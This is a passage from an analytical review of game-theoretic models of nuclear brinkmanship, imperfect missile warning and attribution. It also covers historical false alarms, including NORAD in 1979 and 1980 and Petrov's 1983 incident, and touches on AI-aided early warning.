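With *a* = 1 and *n* = 0.1, an even war (*p* = 0.5) has a conventional rate of 4, and the chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.1/4.1, or 2.4%. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the conventional rate is about 11.1 and the nuclear chance falls to 0.9%. The nuclear chance is the same if the defender has a 10% chance of winning, because that war ends just as quickly.

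A state that fears nuclear escalation may therefore do best to use overwhelming force and end the war quickly. Schram applies this to Hungary in 1956. Soviet leaders thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West, but they sent 30,000 troops and defeated the revolution within about eight days. The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because a government putting down a revolt has many other reasons to act quickly.

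The argument also assumes that *n* stays the same however the war is fought. A sudden, massive offensive might alarm the other side or threaten its nuclear forces. If *n* were three times as high in a lopsided war, at 0.3, the chance of nuclear escalation would be 2.6%, slightly higher than in the even war. Schram acknowledges that rapid decisions or a larger opening strike might increase the risk, and leaves this to future research.

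### What happens when *n* rises

Schram lists several things that would make *n* larger, including accident-prone forces, bigger arsenals, fighting near nuclear sites, and decentralised or automated launch decisions. Doubling *n* from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the chance that an even war turns nuclear, from 2.4% to 4.8%. But leaders anticipate this, and Schram proves that a larger *n* leads to fewer wars, so the overall risk of nuclear war could rise or fall. If all wars were even, they would have to become about half as common to offset the doubled chance of each one turning nuclear.

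A defender may avoid war by giving up what it was defending, so fewer wars do not always mean better deterrence. To deter a challenge, the defender must be strong enough that it is willing to fight and the challenger is not. A larger *n* makes the challenger easier to deter, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight.

Suppose that both sides value the territory at *v*, that fighting costs each of them *c* per unit of time, and that each loses *N* in a nuclear exchange. The challenger stays out if *p* is at least *av*/(*c* + *nN*). The defender is willing to fight if *p* is at least 1 – *av*/(*c* + *nN*). Deterrence requires whichever figure is higher. Here is what happens with *a* = 1, *c* = 5 and *N* = 100:

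| Value of the territory to each side | Chance of winning that the defender needs, *n* = 0.02 | The same, *n* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| High (*v* = 6) | 86% | 60% |
| Low (*v* = 3) | 57% | 70% |

When the territory matters a lot, nuclear risk substitutes for some of the defender's army. When it matters less, the defender needs a larger army to compensate for the danger, and if it can't afford one, the challenger can take the territory without a fight. Schram thinks West Germany mattered enough for nuclear risk to replace some of the conventional forces defending it. In Vietnam, by contrast, the United States might have needed even more conventional forces to remain willing to fight if it had used tactical nuclear weapons.

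Schram excludes the Cuban missile crisis from the model because the nuclear risk there arose without a conventional war, and only the defender in the model can choose how heavily to arm.

### Accidents without machinery

Brinkmanship models rely on the risk of accidents to make threats work, but they contain no sensors, officers or computers that could cause an accident. The modeller assumes that leaders can raise or lower the risk by choosing how long to prolong a crisis or how many troops to send. In Schram's model, *n* is a single number covering both countries and every kind of failure. A lock that stops a rogue officer and a second radar that exposes a false alarm would both appear only as a smaller *n*.

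This makes the models hard to apply to automation. Schram reasonably assumes that a faulty automated system raises *n*, but one that made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced would lower it. We can't determine from the equations which kind a country has. The models can help us work out what leaders would do if the risk changed, but we need other evidence to estimate how much it would change.

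Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, complain that game theorists rarely build a brinkmanship model that captures the specifics of the Cuban missile crisis, let alone put numbers into it. Dixit and colleagues built their own model of the crisis, and their 2023 version lets both sides act and respond over time.

Schelling's original account was richer than most of the mathematics that followed. It describes how a decision in a crisis might depend on who is in the room, whether the staff have finished a particular study, or how someone with delegated authority interprets it. Schelling also recognised that reducing the danger of false alarms beyond a certain point might create greater dangers, which is essentially the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. Powell's and Schram's models replace all of this with a curve or a constant, which makes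 them solvable but leaves out most of what an engineer or a general could change.

If a state gets some of its bargaining power from the fear that it might lose control, the theory also implies that making its forces safer reduces that power. Schelling didn't expect governments to admit to an enemy that they were prone to disastrous errors, so we shouldn't expect them to admit that they left a safety problem unfixed to preserve their bargaining power.

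### Does somebody still have to choose?

The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), object that an accident isn't enough to start a nuclear war. Unless a country has built a doomsday machine, somebody has to decide to launch. If a fault sends one missile into a foreign city, the government of that country still has to choose how to respond. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope on which a climber might slip and drag down a companion. Pauly and McDermott prefer to compare it to a cliff with ledges, where a climber who falls probably lands on one, hurt but still able to decide whether to climb back up.

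This creates a problem for the theory. If leaders always keep the final choice, and no rational leader would choose mutual destruction, it isn't clear why an accident should frighten anyone. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders can't be relied on to stay rational. Fear, anger or humiliation might make them escalate, and no one can predict how an opponent will react under that kind of pressure. They sort Schelling's sources of chance by who is left with a choice:

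| Source of chance | Schelling's examples | Who can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Accident, mechanical failure | The leader, once the accident has happened |
| Loss of self-control | Panic, madness | The leader, but without control over their own reactions |
| Loss of self-control | False alarm, misread intentions | The leader, acting on a false belief |
| Loss of control over others | Predelegation, mischief | Someone other than the leader |
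| Loss of control over others | Limited war | The leader, but the adversary can also choose nuclear war |

The objection is convincing for accidental launches, because one missile isn't yet a war. It is weaker for unauthorised launches, where the leader may have no say. Inadvertent launches are a more awkward case. Pauly and McDermott put false alarms under loss of self-control, but a calm president who trusted the warning system and had always intended to retaliate would give the same order as a panicked one. A more reliable warning might prevent the calm president's launch, but better emotional control wouldn't.

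Pauly and McDermott also criticise Powell for treating risk as "autonomous", meaning that it rises simply because the crisis continues. A modeller could reply that the rising curve can include the chance that a leader makes a terrible decision, as well as launches that no one decided on. Schelling's list already included panic and misunderstanding. This reply preserves the mathematics, but the curve must then depend on who is in charge, what they believe and how the other side has behaved, rather than on time alone.

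The psychology matters for Nalebuff's result too. Pauly and McDermott describe an "illusion of control", in which people at the top of a hierarchy overestimate how well they can direct events. Leaders with this bias will probably think the danger is rising more slowly than it is, and so stay in a crisis too long.

In a roundtable of the same title (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Joshua Rovner went further, raising the possibility that such threats produce neither bargaining power nor escalation. Janice Gross Stein pointed out that the United States had responded to Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine by warning of a severe conventional response to any use of a tactical nuclear weapon, without making nuclear threats of its own. Pauly and McDermott conceded that this restraint, which Schelling would not have advised, seemed to have brought some stability, but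 added that luck might have played a larger part than people like to admit.

### Are there wars that nobody chose?

As Jacques Hymans recounts in the introduction to the roundtable, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in a 1990/91 article that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one reading of the July 1914 crisis. According to that reading, military plans and mobilisation schedules overwhelmed Europe's statesmen. Trachtenberg found little evidence for this. After weeks of stressful negotiation, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to prevent the war. Trachtenberg called this an "abdication of control" rather than a loss of it, and worried that talk of impersonal forces gives politicians an excuse for their decisions.

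Historians and political scientists still argue about 1914. Hymans notes that Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated Trachtenberg's interpretation in print, but other writers have reached conclusions similar to Trachtenberg's. *The problem with accidental war* (Quackenbush, 2023) says that modern research suggests the First World War began through deliberate choices, although theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war. A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, says that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back after provocative incidents, as American officials did in 1962 when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba.

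This is a good reason to doubt that crises often slide into war by themselves. It does less damage to brinkmanship theory than it seems to, because a threat can work if leaders merely believe they might lose control. Trachtenberg's own earlier research on the Cuban missile crisis, which Powell cites, supports this. He found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start one, and that they accepted some risk of this and consciously used it to influence the Soviet Union.

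The models also roughly predict an absence of accidental nuclear wars. Schelling compared a country that gets through a crisis to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and learns very little about how dangerous the game is. If twenty crises each carried a 1.5% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would still be about 74%.

The July crisis is a poor guide to inadvertent launches in any case. Bethmann had weeks to change course and knew roughly what the other powers were doing, whereas a president facing a false warning would have only minutes and would be wrong about whether an attack was under way. The president would still be making a choice, as Trachtenberg and Pauly and McDermott insist, but the outcome would depend largely on how often the warning system is wrong and how much the president trusts it.

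## Models of imperfect warning

Unlike the brinkmanship models, a smaller group of models includes the danger that arises when a government must decide whether to act on a signal that may be wrong. These models can help us assess whether a more accurate warning system makes nuclear war less likely. The answer depends heavily on how leaders and their adversaries respond to the improvement.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

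*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

Wilson (2019) explains in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* why this problem seemed urgent. By late 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who favoured such quick reactions, acknowledged that the bombers would sometimes respond to false alarms. But if they did not respond to false alarms, nobody could be sure they would respond to a real attack. In April 1958, while Schelling was writing, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described how American and Soviet bombers might take off by mistake and meet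 over the Arctic, leading each side to conclude that the other had attacked.

Schelling's first attempt was a simple game in which two states choose whether to attack or wait. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one –0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each state also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or because somebody launches by mistake. Both states know these chances. As with the pre-emption threshold, the outcome depends on whether either chance is above a certain level, here 50%. If either is, war is certain; otherwise, fear adds nothing to the original danger. Schelling had been looking for fears that gradually feed on each other, which this game didn't produce.

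Schelling then gave each state an imperfect warning system and let it choose how much evidence to demand before attacking. Demanding less evidence catches more real attacks but makes the state more likely to attack by mistake after a false alarm. Suppose that both systems catch 90% of attacks and that the other side has a 1% chance of attacking. With the payoffs above, a state would benefit from catching 91% instead if this raised its chance of a mistaken attack by less than about 5 in 100,000. If the other side's chance of attacking rises to 2%, the limit rises to about 11 in 100,000. A state that feels more threatened therefore demands less evidence and becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other state a reason to demand less evidence too.

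This spiral stops only if the states react weakly enough to each other. Suppose a fault adds one percentage point to one state's chance of a mistaken attack. If each state's chance rises by half a point for every point the other's rises, the first state's chance ends up about 1.3 points higher and the other's about 0.7 points higher. If each responds with 0.9 points, the increases are about 5.3 and 4.7 points. If each responds with more than one point, there is no stable equilibrium. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two response rates is less than 1.

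Wilson traces this mathematics to the models of national income that Schelling had worked on as a young economist, and argues that nuclear strategists adopted the idea of stability without paying much attention to the model behind it. Wilson also points out that the states in the model are short-sighted, because each treats the other's chance of attacking as fixed even though it keeps changing. This problem is less serious than it might seem, because Schelling noted that two states could reach the same point if each chose its setting once, without seeing the other's choice.

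At that point, both states would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but neither wants to do so alone. If the states are alike, must have identical systems, and value peace more than a successful surprise attack, the best agreement would be to have no warning systems. Agreements about how much evidence to demand would be hard to enforce, because nobody can observe how much another government will demand in an emergency. Schelling thought that states might do better to make surprise attacks harder, and that the richer state might even pay to improve its opponent's warning system.

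Even a real improvement in a warning system can be what Schelling called "perverse", because it can lead a state to accept more false alarms. For example, suppose that a state can catch 90% of attacks with 10 false alarms in every 10,000 readings, or 95% with 50. It would accept 20 more false alarms to catch the extra 5%, but not 40, so it stays at 90%. A new system gives fewer false alarms at both settings, with 5 at 90% and 15 at 95%. Catching the extra 5% now adds only 10 false alarms, so the state moves to 95%, and false alarms rise from 10 to 15.

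### How much an alarm should convince a leader

Schelling's states adjust how readily they respond. A leader who has just received an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let *q* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real is

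*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 – *q*))

A hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, a million such occasions would include 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. It would also give 999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 1,989 alarms would be real, so the probability that any given alarm is real is about 0.50.

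If engineers reduce false alarms tenfold, there are still 990 real alarms but only about 100 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real rises to about 0.91.

If leaders launch only when they are more than 80% sure that an attack is under way, they never launch on the worse sensor's alarms, but they launch on every alarm from the better sensor, including the 100 false ones. The better sensor therefore raises the number of inadvertent launches from zero to 100 per million occasions. It also allows leaders to launch on warning in 990 of the 1,000 real attacks, up from none.

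The result changes with the chance of an attack before the alarm:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Alarm is real, worse sensor | Alarm is real, better sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (calm) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

In calm times leaders should disbelieve both sensors, so the improvement does not affect launches. In the severe crisis they would believe both, and the better sensor cuts inadvertent launches tenfold. The improvement causes additional inadvertent launches only when the chance of an attack is between about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 250, and even in that range further improvement reduces them. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, for example, leaders start to believe alarms once the false-alarm rate falls below about 1 in 4,000. Inadvertent launches are most common just below that rate, and a sensor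 with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause a tenth as many as one with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

This example is only illustrative, and the sharp jump from zero comes from the fixed threshold of 80%. It also assumes that leaders do the calculation correctly. A leader who hears that the worse sensor is wrong only 0.1% of the time might conclude that an alarm is 99.9% certain to be real, and launch. For such a leader, the better sensor is simply safer. Real sensors also operate continuously, so it isn't obvious what should count as one occasion.

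Leaders may also have time to gather more evidence. If a second sensor had the same error rates and independent errors, its report of an attack would raise the 50% probability of attack after the worse sensor's warning to about 99.9%, and its failure to report one would lower it to about 1%. Gathering evidence takes time, though, and *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) includes this in a model of an intelligence analyst who updates the probability of a threat as evidence arrives and must decide when to alert a leader. It treats the timing as a balance between false alerts and missed ones, given how long the leader's plans take to carry out. A leader with only a few minutes to decide may have to act on evidence that would look inadequate an hour later.

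The threshold depends on whether a country's weapons can survive an attack. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war", and that governments therefore need to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. A country with survivable forces can wait for better evidence. If its leaders demanded 95% certainty, neither sensor would cause an inadvertent launch in the ordinary crisis. Its opponent would also have less reason to fear a hasty launch, and so less reason to launch hastily itself. Schelling distinguished a force prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air, for instance, may cause more crashes, but it reduces the pressure to act on an ambiguous warning.

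### When the defender doesn't know who attacked

The Bayesian example treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but an adversary may be less likely to attack if it expects the victim to detect the attack and retaliate. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) model this response in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had cyberattacks in mind, but their model also covers other attacks that a defender might miss, falsely detect or blame on the wrong state.

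The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal and can retaliate against one or more of the potential attackers. The defender can make three kinds of error: a false alarm, a missed detection, or a misidentification, in which it blames the wrong attacker.

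An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender's payoff is *y* if it retaliates against the guilty attacker and *y* – 1 if it retaliates against an innocent party. Only the attacker knows its own *x*, and only the defender knows *y*.

In equilibrium, an attacker attacks if *x* is greater than the resulting increase in its chance of suffering retaliation. The defender retaliates if *y* is greater than the chance that the suspect is innocent. It calculates that chance with Bayes' rule, but the prior now depends on how often each attacker attacks, which depends on how often the defender retaliates. Baliga and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium. They also show that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more often, because the defender is more likely to blame the aggressive one.

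Better information doesn't always strengthen deterrence in this model. To check whether an improvement does, we can hold everyone's chance of attacking at its old level and recalculate how much an attack would raise each attacker's own risk of retaliation. If that amount doesn't fall for any attacker, none of them will attack more often in the new equilibrium. Baliga and colleagues use this test to work out what several kinds of change would do:

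| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, with real attacks producing the same signals as before | Never increases them |
| More attacks detected, and the new detections never cause retaliation against an innocent state | Never increases them |
| More attacks detected, with no change in how well the defender identifies the culprit | Never increases them |
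| Attacks that the defender noticed but couldn't attribute well enough to retaliate now go unnoticed | Never increases them |
| More attacks detected, but the culprits are especially hard to identify | Can increase them |
| A signal that already causes retaliation becomes more precise | Can increase them |

One of their examples shows how better detection can weaken deterrence. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure of the culprit. It misses a third of attacker 1's attacks and correctly identifies the rest. An upgrade lets it detect all of them, but the third it used to miss now look like attacks by attacker 2. When a signal points to attacker 2, the defender can no longer be sure enough to retaliate. Attacker 2 then attacks at every opportunity, which makes signals pointing to attacker 1 less convincing too. The defender ends up never retaliating, both attackers attack at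 every opportunity, and the chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

More precise signals can also backfire when there is only one attacker. In another example, the defender detects three-quarters of attacks and has a 25% false-alarm rate, and the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. An upgrade then makes a quarter of all attacks unmistakable. These attacks used to cause ordinary alarms, so a larger share of the remaining ordinary alarms is false. The defender becomes less willing to act on them, and the attacker attacks more often, a third of the time.

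### From cyberattacks to missiles

Baliga and colleagues open with a remark by William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, that "a missile comes with a return address". A missile from a known silo field is unlikely to be misidentified, so the result that applies first is the one about false alarms. If a warning system produces fewer of them and detects real attacks equally well, attacking raises a state's risk of retaliation by more, which improves deterrence. The results about misidentification would matter more for a missile fired from a submarine in waters that several nuclear powers patrol. A sensor that detected such launches without identifying who fired them could weaken deterrence.

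Other parts of the model are a poor fit for missiles. The defender can retaliate after any signal, so it never has to launch before its weapons are destroyed. The model also measures deterrence by how often others attack, and counts mistaken retaliation only as a loss to the defender. With nuclear weapons, mistaken retaliation would itself start the war. An innocent state in the model also can't act on the risk that the defender will retaliate against it by mistake. In a nuclear crisis it could strike first, which is the danger that Schelling was trying to model.

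The results also assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is. Baliga and colleagues note that an improvement the attackers don't know about can only help the defender. But it can't deter them, because deterrence depends on what attackers expect.

### How poor intelligence can make a state more aggressive

A warning system can also lead to an attack when it correctly reports that there is no threat. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a country that may secretly build a nuclear bomb and an enemy that may destroy its facilities. The enemy's intelligence system reports either "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a probability α that both sides know. The first country can prove it has no bomb by opening its facilities to inspection, but some governments find inspection so humiliating or politically damaging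 that they would rather be attacked.

The enemy wants to attack only if there is a bomb, so one might expect poor intelligence to make it cautious. It often does the opposite, because a country that expects its enemy to miss a bomb is more likely to build one. Let the first country's payoff be 1 if it gets a bomb and escapes attack, 0 if it builds one and the enemy attacks, *w* if it doesn't build one and is left in peace, and *r* if it doesn't build one but the enemy attacks anyway. If *r* is less than 1 – *w*, the enemy's behaviour changes at a precision of

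(1 – *r*) / (1 – *r* + *w*)

Below this level, the enemy always attacks when the report is "bomb" and sometimes attacks when it is "no bomb". Above it, the enemy never attacks after "no bomb" and sometimes holds back after "bomb". If *r* is at least 1 – *w*, the country has so much to lose from an attack that the enemy behaves cautiously at any level of precision.

In Jelnov and colleagues' example, *w* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.1, so the change comes at a precision of about 86%. The system is right 80% of the time, and the overall chance of an attack is 73%. Even when the country has no bomb and the system correctly reports this, the enemy attacks 37.5% of the time. With a precision of 90%, the same formulas give an overall chance of attack of about 18%, and a zero chance after a correct "no bomb" report.

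Smaller improvements can make the country more likely to build a bomb. Below 86%, a more precise system makes the enemy less likely to attack after a report of "no bomb", so the country becomes more willing to gamble that the system will miss its bomb. In the same example, raising the precision from 60% to 80% increases the chance that a country unwilling to accept inspection builds a bomb from about 63% to 82%. Even so, Jelnov and colleagues find that both sides do at least as well when the intelligence is better. The country under suspicion might therefore want to leak information to its enemy, much as Schelling's richer state might pay for its opponent's warning system.

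Jelnov and colleagues apply the model to Iraq in 2003, when Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate fully with inspectors and the United States invaded over weapons that didn't exist. The model is less suited to a crisis between nuclear powers, because the enemy in it carries out a limited strike and doesn't have to fear nuclear retaliation, whereas a country that attacked Russia or the United States on suspicion would. But the model shows why an "all clear" may not reassure a government that knows its sensors are poor and thinks its adversary is exploiting that weakness.

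### Hidden interference with launch systems

Governments can also be wrong about whether their own weapons will work. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper, 2017) adds cyberattacks on launch systems to the game of Chicken. Two states in a nuclear stand-off choose whether to stand firm or submit. Each prefers winning (*w*) to a compromise (*c*), a compromise to giving way (*s*), and giving way to a nuclear exchange (*d*). If a state stands firm, its attack may fail because the other side has interfered with its command system. Soper then treats that state as if it had submitted.

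The interference has to be very reliable before it changes who wins. It must succeed with a probability greater than

(*s* – *d*) / (*s* – *d* + *w* – *c*)

If avoiding nuclear war is worth 99 times as much as the difference between winning and compromising, the threshold is 99%. A state whose chance of disabling its opponent's forces is above the threshold can always stand firm, and an opponent without the same ability has to give way. If both states have it, both stand firm, but a full nuclear exchange becomes less likely than in the original game because so many attacks fail.

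Below the threshold, interference does not change the probability of a nuclear exchange. Chicken has an equilibrium in which each state chooses at random whether to stand firm. In this example each does so 1% of the time, so the chance of an exchange is 1 in 10,000. If each state can disable half of the other's attacks, each takes more risks and stands firm 2% of the time. The chance that both stand firm and both attacks succeed is still 1 in 10,000.

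This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Soper's measure leaves out one-sided attacks. When both states stand firm and each attack has an even chance of failing, exactly one attack succeeds half the time. That happens in 2 cases out of 10,000, so the chance that at least one country suffers a nuclear attack triples, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Soper gives the victim the same payoff as if it had backed down, which is hard to defend.

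The basic game also assumes that both sides know how well the interference works, but a state that revealed such an ability would give its opponent a chance to fix the weakness. Soper therefore sketches an extension in which neither side knows the other's capability. A state with only a weak capability can't tell whether it is playing ordinary Chicken or facing an opponent that will always stand firm. It may refuse to back down because it wrongly believes its missiles will launch.

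### What follows for better detection

Theory supports reducing false alarms more strongly than detecting more attacks. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, but improving detection sometimes does. In Schelling's model, both sides already set their systems to be more sensitive than is in their joint interest. However, an improvement that strengthens deterrence can also increase inadvertent launches.

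We can see this by putting the two sensors from the Bayesian example into a version of Baliga and colleagues' model with one adversary. Suppose the adversary wants to attack on 1,000 of every million occasions, and the defender launches only if it is at least 80% sure that it is under attack. A deterrable adversary gains half as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation, while an undeterrable one gains more than it would lose.

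| Adversary and sensor | Real attacks per million occasions | Inadvertent launches per million occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrable, worse sensor | 1,000 | 0 |
| Deterrable, better sensor | about 400 | about 50 |
| Undeterrable, worse sensor | 1,000 | 0 |
| Undeterrable, better sensor | 1,000 | about 100 |

With the worse sensor, the defender never believes an alarm, so nothing deters the adversary. The better sensor makes retaliation credible. The deterrable adversary then attacks less often, until an alarm is only just convincing enough to act on, and the defender launches on about half of its alarms. The better sensor causes some inadvertent launches, but far fewer than the attacks it prevents. Against the undeterrable adversary, the same sensor prevents no attacks and adds 100 inadvertent launches. The result would be similar for an adversary that never wanted to attack, if the defender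 wrongly thought that it might.

The benefit of better detection therefore depends on whether there are attacks for it to deter. If a country's submarines would survive any first strike, its adversary already expects retaliation, and being able to launch on warning adds little deterrence. Horowitz (2026) makes a related, informal argument that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

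The literature since 2024 seems to contain no formal model of AI-aided missile warning, although several recent works come close. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how technology affects detection, but of secret weapons programmes rather than missiles. It assumes that the chance of detection is 50% when the technologies for hiding and finding a programme are evenly matched, and that better methods of combining sensor data make that chance more sensitive to a technological advantage.

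*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) treats an alliance's decision to retaliate like a medical test, with true and false positives. Each of four members votes on whether to retaliate, and two votes are enough. The alliance retaliates against about 92% of real attacks on average, excluding a case in which the members vote almost at random. The number of votes required works much like the threshold on a sensor. If each member is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, an alliance that requires two votes retaliates against 99.6% of real attacks and after 5.2% of false scares. Requiring three votes lowers these rates to 94.8% and 0.4%.

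A model of AI in early warning would also need to drop the assumption, common to most of this work, that governments know how often their systems are wrong. Suppose leaders believe they have the better sensor from the Bayesian example, but in an unfamiliar crisis its false-alarm rate is that of the worse one. They would think each alarm was 91% likely to be real when the true figure was 50%, and they would launch at every alarm. The result would be about 1,000 inadvertent launches per million occasions, compared with 100 if the sensor were as good as they thought and none if they knew how bad it was.

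## The record of false alarms

Our best evidence of how real warning systems fail comes from declassified documents and from people who were on duty. In the three American cases below, no sensor detected anything, and the false warning came from a computer or a drill. In the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, the sensors picked up something real, and a computer or its operators misread it.

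### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and silos. NORAD's staff couldn't tell immediately that the alarm was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president.

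Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and officers there noticed within a minute that the two didn't match. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. The conference judged the attack false in under six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

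It is less clear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recalled hearing from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that William Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that date. But the hour also fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, and a later Archive posting quotes Odom as saying he monitored that night's conference call. Gates's story may mix details from the two alarms.

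Software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display, contrary to newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

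### June 1980: the failed chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later many more. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command still ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because the duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give this account in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

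The missile counts on the warning screens then became inconsistent. Brown's second memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), records that Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first warning. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200. Soon afterwards, it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

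Officers told the senators' investigators that they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow the sequence of a real attack, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts. The alarm still lasted 32 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off the usual precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

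To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its staff couldn't see what they were sending. This explanation is probably right, but two facts leave some doubt. Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. In a six-second alarm on 28 May, one command post had seen 9,000 missiles, a number that stray twos don't explain.

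The fault recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it. NORAD had installed software to block it, but the software failed, and the crews started their engines a second time. NORAD later changed the format of the test message and added a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

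### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the control centre south of Moscow that night, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were 50/50.

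The London think tank Chatham House has reconstructed, mostly from interviews, why Petrov judged the warning false. No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches, and he didn't believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles from one base. He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service, and he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. When the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, he became more suspicious, because it shouldn't have been able to reach that rating in those conditions.

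Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the likely cause was sunlight. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite with a different view the following year. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's statement that Petrov checked other satellites and their readings matched, because a reflection of this kind should be visible only from a particular angle.

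Petrov had perhaps eight to fifteen minutes to check the warnings. Nobody has established how far up the chain of command the alarm went. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, since officers there seem to have called Petrov for more information.

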